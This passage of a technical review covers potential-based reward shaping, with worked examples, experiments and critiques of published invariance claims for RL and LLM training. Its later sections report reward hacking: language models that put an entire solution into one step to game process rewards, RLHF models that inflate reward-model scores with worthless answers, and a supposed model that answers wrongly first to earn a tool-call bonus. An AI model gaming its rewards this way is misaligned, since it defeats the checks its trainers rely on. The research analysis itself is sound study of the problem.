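Φ(s') is the same for every next action, so it can move outside the maximum, which shows that the two expressions are equal. For example, in the two-square corridor with Φ(s1) = 0.5 and Q₀ = 0, the first step from s0 to s1 produces a gap of 0.45 for both learners. The shaped learner gets it as a reward of 0.9 × 0.5, while the unshaped learner gets it because its table starts with a value of 0.5 for s1.

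The two tables differ by Φ(s) in each state, which doesn't affect comparisons between actions in that state. Most rules for choosing actions in reinforcement learning depend only on these comparisons. For example, a learner might always take the action with the highest estimated value, or do so except for occasional random moves. Under any such rule, the two learners choose each action with the same probability.

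An unchanged optimum does not guarantee unchanged learning. If a shaped and an unshaped learner both start with value estimates of zero, they learn differently, just as two unshaped learners would if they started with different estimates. A designer could make them learn identically by starting the shaped learner's estimates at −Φ, but that would also cancel any help from the shaping.

Wiewiora cites earlier work on how starting values affect learning in tasks with a goal to reach. If the values are too low, the first action the agent tries soon looks better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it. It may then need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem before it finds the goal even once. With optimistic starting values and deterministic moves, the number grows only polynomially.

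Bahrpeyma warns against extending the equivalence without qualification to neural networks or to policies that depend on the absolute size of the values. A network does not store a separate value for each state, so updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

### Exact policy gradients

Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the policy directly. Let θ stand for all the parameters of a policy network and J(θ) for its expected return. The policy gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the expected return fastest. Potential-based shaping lowers the return of every run by Φ(x₀), so the expected return under the shaped reward is

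J'(θ) = J(θ) − E[Φ(x₀)].

The environment draws the starting state x₀ before the agent acts, so the last term does not depend on θ and its gradient is zero. Therefore ∇J'(θ) = ∇J(θ).

This derivation makes no assumption about the network. If two copies of a network start with the same parameters and follow the exact gradient with the same step sizes, one with shaping and one without, they remain identical throughout training, so they would also act identically in situations that never came up in training. This full learning invariance holds for both good and bad potentials, so shaping would neither help nor hurt a learner with exact gradients.

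Computing the exact gradient requires averaging over every possible run, so practical algorithms estimate it from a sample of runs. For each action taken, the algorithm computes the return from that point on and changes the parameters to make the action more likely, in proportion to that return. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the return that follows a visit to s. This makes Φ(s) a baseline, which is a quantity that depends only on the state and is subtracted from the return. A baseline leaves the average of the gradient estimates unchanged, because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and the baseline's effects on them cancel, but it does change the variance of the estimates.

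Suppose an agent in s1 goes right or left with equal probability the first time and always goes right afterwards. Its return from s1 is 1 if it first goes right and 0.81 if it first goes left. Let the policy have a single parameter, the log-odds of going right. The next table gives the gradient estimate from one sampled action, where a positive estimate makes going right more likely.

| Potential of s1 | Agent went right | Agent went left | Average |
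|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.500 | −0.405 | +0.0475 |
| 0.9 | +0.050 | +0.045 | +0.0475 |
| −10 | +5.500 | −5.405 | +0.0475 |

With a potential of 0.9, close to the true value of s1, every sample pushes the policy in the right direction. With a potential of 0, it takes about 90 samples to reduce the random error in their average to the size of the average itself. With a potential of −10, it takes about 13,000.

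### Where real training departs from the exact gradient

Sampling noise is one departure, and algorithms usually reduce it with a critic's estimate V(s) of the value of each state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed a widely used way of combining the critic with sampled rewards. For each step, they compute the residual

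δ = r + γV(s') − V(s),

which is positive if the step went better than the critic expected. The estimated advantage of an action is the residual of that step, plus γλ times the next residual, plus (γλ)² times the one after, and so on. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the sum telescopes into the full sampled return minus V(s), so errors in the critic cause no bias but the estimate is noisy. At lower settings there is less noise, but an inaccurate critic biases the gradient.

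Schulman and colleagues point out that this procedure is itself a form of reward shaping. The residual is the shaped reward for a potential equal to V, and the algorithm discounts it by γλ per step instead of the usual γ. The agent is therefore already shaping its reward with its own critic, and a designer's Φ adds to that shaping. Training on the reward shaped by Φ with a critic V' yields the same advantages as training on the original reward with the critic V' + Φ. If V' has learned to equal V − Φ, shaping with Φ has no effect on the advantages. Until then, it helps or hurts depending on whether V' + Φ estimates the true values better or worse than the critic would have without it.

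The steeper discount also determines how shaping guides the agent. Potential-based rewards telescope under the discount γ, but they don't telescope fully under γλ. If the critic still outputs 0 everywhere, the shaping part of the estimated advantage is

−Φ(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(s₁) + γλΦ(s₂) + (γλ)²Φ(s₃) + …],

where s₀ is the current state and s₁, s₂, … are the states the agent visits next. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights on the future potentials add up to about 0.83 and halve roughly every 11 steps. The agent is thus rewarded for reaching promising states within the next dozen or so steps. At λ = 1 the factor (1 − λ) is 0 and this guidance disappears. Shaping can still change the noise in that case, but it carries no information about which way to go.

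Many training programs also normalise rewards, dividing each one by a running estimate of how much returns vary. If shaping makes returns vary more, the program scales down the reward for the task along with everything else. The divisor also changes during training, so the program may divide the payment for entering a state and the deduction for leaving it by different numbers, and the two no longer cancel exactly. (Language-model training often normalises rewards within a group of answers instead, which has effects of its own.)

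All of this affects exploration, because the agent's current policy determines which states it visits and learns from. A good potential can help the agent reach its first success much sooner, but a bad one can lead it into a corner that it becomes less likely to leave as its policy grows less random.

### Walls, lava and a limited view

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested several of these effects with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They did 160 training runs on two navigation tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, with 10 random seeds for each combination of task, view and reward. They registered the conditions, measurements and statistical tests of each experiment before running it.

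Both tasks use a 9×9 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening separates them. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is a line of lava with one opening, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. The layout changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a window of 7×7 or 5×5 squares. It receives a reward between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, depending on speed, and nothing if it steps into the lava or runs out of time after 324 steps.

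Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials, both equal to −1 at the start and rising to 0 at the goal. One was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and the other on the length of the shortest path around them. As a control, they used a bonus that rewarded every move that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. The next table shows the success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learning gives a higher number.

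| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Non-potential bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential helped compared with no shaping, both with the smaller view (p = 0.007) and with the larger one, where the gain was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0499). Unshaped agents mostly failed because they never found the opening, and the shortest-path potential leads straight through it. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference in the lava task, and it significantly slowed learning in the wall task with the smaller view.

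None of the 20 runs with the non-potential bonus learned anything. An agent can earn up to about 2.0 in discounted bonuses by moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal. The straight-line potential uses the same distances but later subtracts any bonus it gives, and most of the agents trained with it learned the task.

### Lava deaths and loops

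Khabibullaev and Dandekar derived some of their predictions from the shaping reward on single steps, including one about the final step. As usual, they set the potential to 0 in terminal states, which include lava. The potential is negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava from a square s gives a positive shaping reward of −Φ(s). Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, dying and succeeding receive the same total shaping reward, so only the task reward separates them, and lava is never the best choice. But an inexperienced agent reacts to the large reward for stepping into lava long before it has learned what it gives up by dying, so they predicted more deaths early in training.

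That is what happened. The next table gives the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| View | No shaping | Shortest-path potential | Straight-line potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 0.225 | 0.289 | 0.533 |
| 5×5 | 0.187 | 0.430 | 0.582 |

The shaping reward for the final step cannot be the whole explanation, because it is about the same size for both potentials, yet the straight-line potential led to far more deaths with the larger view. The straight-line potential also rewards the agent for heading towards the goal across the lava, which would bring it to the edge more often. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar classify the death rates as exploratory.

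Another prediction was that a learner that looks only a short way ahead might learn to wander, even though the discounted total of the shaping rewards still cancels. As with a mismatched discount, potential-based shaping differs from a plain reward for progress, Φ(s') − Φ(s), by a term on every step, here (γ − 1)Φ(s'). With γ = 0.99 and a negative potential, this term is a small positive reward, even if the agent turns on the spot or bumps into a wall. At the start it is 0.01 per step. Over a full episode of 324 steps, these rewards can add up to 3.24 before discounting, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps.

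In the wall task with the smaller view, all 10 unshaped runs learned the task, but 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned it. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected a total undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with about 2.1 for an episode that reached the goal. This fits the explanation based on the per-step payment.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar then tested that explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states, which turns the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of the 10 new runs never learned, and the overall rate of looping did not fall, so the per-step reward cannot explain the failures on its own. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other possible causes, which they didn't test. When the agent sees only a small part of the map, the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ,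 because Φ depends on the agent's position on the whole map. Reward normalisation may also have distorted the scale of the shaping.

Their registered prediction that shaping would help more with the smaller view also failed. They measured how many steps successful agents took from the crossing to the goal, and found no clear difference between the two views in how much shaping helped.

This is a single preprint, with two small grids and one PPO configuration that was not tuned for each reward. The experiment with the shifted potential was added after the first results were known. The potentials were also computed from a map that the agent couldn't see, so the gains may come partly from that extra information rather than from shaping. Even so, the failed runs show that a policy-invariant bonus can change the outcome of training.

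### Adding a constant to the potential

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko show that adding the same number to every non-terminal potential can determine whether an agent learns within a given amount of training, even though it doesn't change which states the potential marks as promising.

Their argument starts from the first update of a Q-learning table whose entries all equal Q_init. The target is the shaped reward plus γQ_init, so the entry rises only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q_init. If it rises, the agent tends to repeat the action, and if it falls, the agent tries something else. For shaping to guide exploration from the start, steps towards the goal should earn more than this threshold and steps away from it should earn less. Adding b/(γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential adds b to the reward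 of every step except the last, so the designer can choose b to put the rewards on the correct sides of the threshold.

Müller and Kudenko first used a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal value function as the potential. As in the corridor, the best actions then earn exactly 0 and all others earn less. When every table entry started at 0, the agent quickly found good routes. When the entries started at 1 or −1, it failed to converge within 100,000 steps. At 1, even the best action's entry falls after the first try, so the agent moves on to other actions. At −1, a poor action's entry can rise above those of untried actions, so the agent repeats it.

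Another set of grid experiments used a potential based on distance, a reward only at the goal and several starting tables. Only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. Müller and Kudenko also tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, agents solved the task reliably with only two of the shifts tested. In the cart-pole task, agents learned faster with a shift of zero or below than with no shaping, but any positive shift kept performance close to zero.

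The shift has a drawback at the end of an episode, because the terminal potential has to stay at 0. With γ = 0.95, adding 1 to the reward of each ordinary step requires lowering the non-terminal potentials by 20, which adds 20 to the reward of the last step. In a grid with a reward of −1 per step, some runs with the recommended shift learned very quickly. Others got stuck returning to a square where an earlier episode had been cut off, because ending there had been rewarded as highly as reaching the goal.

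Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, have a small vision-language model compare pairs of images and learn a potential from its judgements. They argue that inaccurate judgements only reduce the gain in learning speed and do not risk a worse learned policy. This is true of the optimal policies, and may be true of what an agent learns if training continues long enough and the agent keeps exploring, but it is not true of every finite training run. In the wall task with the smaller view, training with an accurate potential failed 3 times in 10, while unshaped training never failed.

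### Do better potentials fix the problem?

Shaping should work best with an ideal potential. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this case in a trading game that can be solved mathematically, using the optimal value function as the potential. It compares five PPO runs on the original reward with five on the shaped reward, matched in initial weights and market movements. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval runs from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of the five pairs improved. Five pairs are too few to rule out a sizeable benefit or harm. Shaping also increased the step-to-step variation in reward by about 75%. On average, the shaped reward measures how far each action is from the best one, but random market movements also change the value of the next state, which adds noise.

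Outside such solved games, the optimal values are unknown. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) instead use the agent's current estimate of these values, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential, and update it as the estimate improves. They tested DQN agents on 40 Atari games, with five runs per game and value of η. With the best non-zero η for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6. Choosing the best of six settings after seeing the scores makes the method look better than it would with a setting fixed in advance. Among fixed settings, an η of about 2 worked best across all games.

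Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence only for value tables and only when η is below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 for the discount factor of 0.99 in their Atari experiments. The best-performing η was about 400 times larger. They also show that, in a simple form of value learning, their shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the reward by 1 + η. In the Atari experiments they kept the learning rate fixed for all values of η, so part of the improvement may come from an effectively higher learning rate.

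An earlier experiment, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), found a different kind of benefit. Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, adding rewards for an upright posture, a target height and symmetrical joints, either directly or as potentials. Over ten runs of each kind, the potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but the variance between runs was about half that of the other two versions. It also tolerated changes in the weights of the added rewards much better. When the weights ranged from a tenth to ten times their tuned values, agents with direct rewards often sacrificed running performance to collect them.

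The humanoid experiment does not test the theorem exactly. Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the correct discount in the shaping term, so they used Φ(s') − Φ(s), although the learner's discount factor was 0.99. For a given weight, this mismatch adds at each step one hundredth of the reward they had added directly in the other version. They gave up policy invariance for stable training, and the remaining bias was small.

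### When shaping provably saves training

Unlike the invariance theorem, results about speed have to assume that the hint is good in some measurable way.

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the designer has an estimate of each state's optimal value, and that the true value is never more than β times the estimate. The paper's algorithm extends an existing one that adds exploration bonuses for rarely tried actions. The new algorithm uses the estimate to scale these bonuses and caps the learned value of each state at β times the estimate. If a state's cap is low enough, the algorithm can stop exploring that state early. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies to the right, a good estimate can rule out the left half.

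Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on total regret, the return lost over all of training compared with always following the best policy. Its fastest-growing term depends only on the states that the estimate couldn't rule out. This explains how prior knowledge can reduce exploration, but it isn't a result about potential-based shaping, because the algorithm uses the estimate in the exploration bonuses and the caps and never adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. They also remark that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly rely on hand-designed rewards that may change the optimal policy.

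A measure called the effective horizon, which Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan introduced in 2023, applies more directly to potentials. It describes how far ahead a simple algorithm has to plan, and how many random trials it needs, to find an optimal policy. Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, start from an upper bound on this horizon that correlates strongly with the amount of training DQN and PPO need. In simplified form, the bound grows with the logarithm of

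Q(s, a) × V(s) / Δ(s)²,

where Q is the value of an action if the agent then acts at random, V is the optimal value of the state, and Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both Q and V but leaves Δ unchanged. If Q and V are both 100 and the gap is 1, the fraction is 10,000. With a potential of 98, it falls to 4. The choice between the actions is the same, but a difference of 1 is much easier to detect between values near 2 than between values near 100.

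Cooke and colleagues recommend a potential halfway between V and the highest Q in each state. If those two values differ, one factor in the fraction becomes negative and the other stays positive, so the logarithm is undefined. The recommendation is therefore a heuristic supported by experimental evidence. In a 5-by-5 grid, over 500 runs per reward, DQN learned faster with this potential than with the original reward. With a third reward, which had the same optimal policy but came from a different method, DQN got stuck and did not reach the goal. The experiment doesn't show how to find a good potential, because calculating the recommended one requires the optimal values.

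### Harm done during training

The theorem does not limit the damage an agent does while it is still learning. In a simulator, an early death only wastes time. But a robot that learns on real hardware can break itself, and an agent that learns while connected to other people's systems can damage them. The death rates in the lava task therefore show a limitation of the guarantee, even in the runs that ended well. Among agents with the smaller view, those with the shortest-path potential learned the task much faster than those without shaping, but they died in 43% of early episodes, compared with 19%.

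Total regret includes what happens during training, but only as the original reward measures it. In LavaCrossing, an agent earns 0 whether it dies or runs out of time, so a bound on regret doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes. If the designer minds deaths more than timeouts, the reward doesn't reflect that preference, and potential-based shaping can't add it.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to discourage deaths by lowering the potential of the squares next to the lava. The share of early episodes ending in lava was 0.563 with this change and 0.533 without it, and learning was no faster. The lower potential reduces the shaping reward for approaching the lava, but it also increases the shaping reward for stepping in, which is −Φ(s). To make death itself worse for the agent, the designer would have to add a penalty to the original reward, which can change the optimal policy. The alternative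 is to block the fatal moves in software.

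## Do the guarantees hold when language models are trained with reinforcement learning?

Text generation is also an MDP, and nothing in the theorem is specific to robots or grid worlds. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. The policy is the language model, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

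The reward usually comes only at the end of the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, scores the finished answer by how much people would probably like it. In mathematics and programming, a checking program can return 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model may write thousands of tokens before it receives that single number, so researchers have turned to shaping for the same reason as in the long corridor.

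### Exact shaping cancels out

Training on text usually uses no discounting (γ = 1), so shaping adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each token. If the potential of every finished text is 0, including texts that the length limit cuts off, the shaping rewards for a whole answer add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer to that prompt.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes it as a variant of PPO without a learned critic. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in that answer.

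Suppose four answers to a prompt earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the prompt has a potential of 0.3, shaping changes the rewards to 0.7, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.3. The mean falls to 0.2, but the standard deviation stays at 0.5 and the advantages do not change. Exact shaping therefore has no effect under GRPO when a program adds it to an answer's total reward. To guide learning, the program has to credit each step separately. Shaping then acts as a baseline, as it does for other policy gradients.

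Many training programs also penalise the model for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last token. The penalty depends on the policy, so it isn't an ordinary MDP reward. The guarantee still holds, because a given policy incurs the same penalty with or without shaping, and shaping lowers every policy's expected reward by the same amount.

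The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also shows this. Its probability of giving an answer is proportional to

π_ref(answer) × exp(reward / β),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability. Exact shaping multiplies this expression by exp(−Φ(prompt)/β) for every answer, and the factor disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

### A final potential that is not zero

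Suppose two correct answers each receive a reward of 1, the prompt has a potential of 0, and the finished answers have potentials of 0.2 and 0.9. With shaping, the total rewards are 1.2 and 1.9. Both answers were optimal under the original reward, but only the second still is.

GRPO can amplify even a tiny difference in reward because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group contains only these two answers, the original rewards are equal, so both advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With the leftover potentials, the advantages become −1 and +1, and they would be the same if the potentials were a hundred times smaller. Training then pushes the model away from a correct answer as strongly as it would from a wrong one.

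A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. The best policy would give the two answers in the same proportion as the reference model if there were no leftover potentials. With β = 0.1, the leftover potentials multiply the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by exp(0.7/0.1), or about 1,100.

The final potential is especially important for text because each state can be reached in only one way, by writing exactly that text. Any reward for individual steps can therefore be written as a potential difference, Φ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the sum of the step rewards up to s. Since every step reward fits this formula, the guarantee comes entirely from the condition Müller and Kudenko state for finite episodes, that every terminal state has a potential of 0. This means the step rewards must add up to the same total for every complete answer to a prompt.

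### Published claims of invariance

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim invariance for a reward that does not meet this condition. They trained a model to score the quality of written reasoning, using 103,000 pairs of reasoning texts that all led to correct answers. During reinforcement learning, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

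1 − α + α × (quality score between 0 and 1),

with α = 0.2, so correct answers earn between 0.8 and 1. Their theorem states that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as a plain reward of 1 for correct answers.

The proof treats the quality score as a potential and sets it to 0 whenever the final answer is wrong. This potential is not a function of the state, because a half-written answer doesn't determine whether the finished one will be correct. Keeping the potential at 0 until the answer is complete easily fixes that problem, but the next step can't be fixed. Zhang and colleagues add up the potential differences and set the prompt's potential to 0, which leaves the potential of the finished answer as their bonus. They then repeat the standard proof with the Bellman equation, which needs the final potential to be 0, but that would make their bonus 0 too.

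A weaker guarantee holds if the model can learn to answer every prompt correctly. The best policy under this reward then always answers correctly, though it must also produce the highest-scoring reasoning. Real models make mistakes, so a less accurate policy can earn more reward. A policy that is right 90% of the time with a quality score of 0.2 earns 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time with a quality score of 0.9 earns 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784.

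Zhang and colleagues want the model to prefer some correct answers to others, and their results suggest that this helps. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, was trained with GRPO, the quality bonus raised its average score from 44.0% to 46.0% on five mathematics benchmarks and from 27.9% to 31.1% on five science and general reasoning benchmarks. A truly invariant bonus added to the total in the same way would have had no effect.

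In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more careful. They trained models that answer questions about images and can run code, for example to zoom in on a detail. The program prompts the model for an answer before and after the tool call, and scores each answer 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The reward for the tool call is the second score minus the first. They present this as potential-based shaping, state the condition on terminal states, and call the result "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". They explain that the program applies the difference to whole answers after group normalisation, and that the early answers only approximate the value of a state.

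Another gap is that the difference starts from the model's answer just before the tool call, which the model can influence, rather than from the prompt. A model that is right both before and after the call earns 1 − 1 = 0, while one that is wrong before and right after earns 1 − (−1) = 2. Feng and colleagues prove that a model can't increase this reward by writing its final answer early, but it could do so by getting the first answer wrong. The trained models show no obvious sign of this, since their outputs became shorter and they made fewer tool calls. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%.

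In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, a language model supplies the potential, but the agent being trained is a small grid-world controller. The language model divides a task into subgoals and scores how close the agent is to the current one. The paper's proposition is that any bounded score leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof assumes endless episodes, in which discounting removes the final potential, but the numerical check uses a task that ends after two successful steps. The best policy for that task is worth 0.9. With a potential of 1 in every non-terminal state and 0 at the end, its value should fall to −0.1. The paper reports 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the discounted final potential, which should have been 0.

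The best policy happened to stay the same in every case the paper tested. A potential of −2 in the final state and 0 elsewhere would have changed it, as in the two-square corridor.

The paper's algorithm also breaks the cancellation when the subgoal changes. It adds the new state's score for the old subgoal, but on the next step it deducts that state's score for the new subgoal. An agent that has just finished a subgoal may therefore gain a score near 1 and then lose only a score near 0. The agent keeps the difference as a bonus, and could collect it many times if it can make the planner repeat subgoals. Scoring that state for the new subgoal both times would fix this.

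The paper warns that the guarantee would not hold if the language model gave invalid scores. The researchers switched off shaping in their only training experiment because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware, so the experiment doesn't test shaping.

### Rewards for reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. These scores don't generally add up to the same total for every answer, so the guarantee of the potential-based shaping theorem doesn't generally apply to them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless calls process reward models a direct application of potential-based shaping and claims the guarantee for them.

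*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula, in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the step is correct. The reward for a step with a probability of 0.9 is about −0.105. A correct solution with twenty such steps gets 1 − 2.11 = −1.11, which is lower than the −0.105 for a wrong solution with one such step. Using the probability itself as the reward favors longer solutions instead, because each additional step adds 0.9.

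The guide's example of a potential is the fraction of steps that are logically valid. The differences in potential between successive steps add up to the final fraction, so a correct answer with one faulty step earns less than a correct answer with none. Many people would prefer this, but it breaks policy invariance because it can change which policies are optimal.

One natural potential does preserve the ranking without a final value of 0. Let Φ be the estimated probability that the model will solve the problem from this point, and let the finished answer have a potential of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. If the shaping has weight α, the total reward is

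(1 + α) × outcome − α × Φ(prompt),

which ranks policies exactly as the outcome does. GRPO removes both the factor and the constant. With a separate KL penalty and no normalisation, the factor 1 + α makes the reward count for slightly more relative to the penalty, so the best policy does change a little.

This potential differs from the correctness of past steps, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the two can be unrelated. A solution may be correct so far but lead nowhere, or may contain an error and still reach the right answer.

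*Stop Summation* (2025) reports several kinds of reward hacking with process reward models, which score each reasoning step. In one case, the program subtracted the average step reward of the other answers in the group from every step. The model learned to put its entire solution into one step, which defeated the purpose of checking the steps separately. Such a baseline can distort rewards even when the shaping is exact. If two answers have the same total but one has two steps and the other six, subtracting 0.1 from each step lowers the first total by 0.2 and the second by 0.6. In another run, the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards, and accuracy collapsed after 365 training steps.

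According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), *Stop Summation* traced much of this hacking to adding up the step rewards, and substantially reduced it by using the lowest future step reward instead of the sum. A model can't raise the minimum by adding steps. Using the minimum doesn't satisfy the invariance theorem either, since a correct answer with one weak step still scores lower than a correct answer with none.

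Process rewards sometimes don't help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many designs, including scores from another language model and automatic checks of intermediate values. None gave a useful learning signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets.

Better results come from methods that measure progress by the model's own chance of success. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, compare two of them. At several points in a solution, the program makes the model write short completions and counts how many give the correct answer. The fraction is the potential. In the older method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), the advantage of a segment that starts in state s is

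R + α(R − Φ(s)),

where R is the final outcome. R − Φ(s) is the sum of all potential differences from s to the end when the final potential equals R.

Ai and colleagues object that a model could deliberately get into a bad position to earn a bonus for recovering. This would be a risk if the program added the bonuses for all segments into one total. But when the program uses the formula as an advantage for a single segment, Φ(s) is a baseline. A segment that makes success less likely still lowers the average R that follows it, so the exact gradient doesn't reward getting into a bad position.

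SHAPE uses only the change in potential over the segment and multiplies the new potential by a factor that falls from 1 to as little as 0.9 as the segment gets longer. This makes long segments less rewarding, especially when the model is already likely to succeed. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the original policy. They claim only that correct solutions always earn more than incorrect ones. As with Zhang and colleagues' reward, this does not determine the ranking of policies that make mistakes.

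The next table shows average accuracy and the average number of tokens per answer on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 | 54.7%, 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 | 59.4%, 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 | 77.5%, 7,404 |

SHAPE gives up invariance to get shorter answers, and it also improves accuracy. MRT's answers were 14% to 24% shorter than GRPO's, which is harder to explain because nothing in MRT's formula rewards short answers. The exact gradient would not produce this shortening, so the cause is probably the approximations of real training, such as noisy estimates from a few completions.

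Another limitation of SHAPE's potential is that its completions are very short, for example 16 tokens, so they measure whether the model could answer at that point. A step that prepares a long calculation may greatly improve the chance of eventual success without improving this score. SHAPE's shaping term gives such a step no credit, because it rewards each segment only for the immediate change in the score.

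*PGPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that act over many turns. It estimates potentials from groups of attempts that pass through the same state, then computes advantages from the differences between those potentials. The paper states the invariance result only for the classical setting, where the potential is fixed.

### Transforming the reward to prevent hacking

In RLHF, "reward shaping" often refers instead to changing the reward model's score before training on it. This is done to prevent reward hacking, in which the language model learns to get high scores with bad answers. Fu and colleagues compared several such transformations by training Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO. They had another language model compare the resulting answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The next table shows how often the trained model won, adjusted for the length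 of its answers.

| Transformation of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.00% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56% |
| Rescale by the lowest and highest scores so far | 66.98% |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.81% |

When trained on the raw score, the model earned more and more reward while its answers became almost worthless. Fu and colleagues' own method, preference as reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference answer and applies the sigmoid function, which maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1. As the score increases, the reward rises steeply and then levels off, so the model gains little from raising an already high score.

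The sigmoid preserves the ranking of single answers, but not of policies. For example, if three answers have centred scores of 0, 2 and 6, a policy that always gives the second averages 2, and a policy that gives the first and third equally often averages 3. After the sigmoid, the scores are about 0.50, 0.88 and 1.00, so the first policy averages 0.88 and the second only 0.75. With a KL penalty, the best policy changes too. At β = 0.1, the raw scores multiply the odds of the third answer over the second by exp(40), while the transformed scores multiply them by only about 3. If the score of 6 is a mistake by the reward model, the transformation removes most of the pressure to exploit it.

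At any given moment, rescaling by the lowest and highest scores subtracts one constant from the reward and divides by another, which preserves the ranking of all policies by expected reward. Yet it raised the win rate from 0.10% to 66.98%. The KL penalty probably explains part of this improvement. Dividing the reward by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as making the penalty ten times stronger, and Fu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty also reduced hacking. They say bounded rewards help in large part because the critic has difficulty learning from very large returns. Dividing by the standard deviation also preserves the ranking, but it didn't help at all.

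In further experiments, PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO, which has no critic and already normalises rewards. When the reward has only two values, no increasing transformation changes GRPO's advantages, because normalisation cancels it out.

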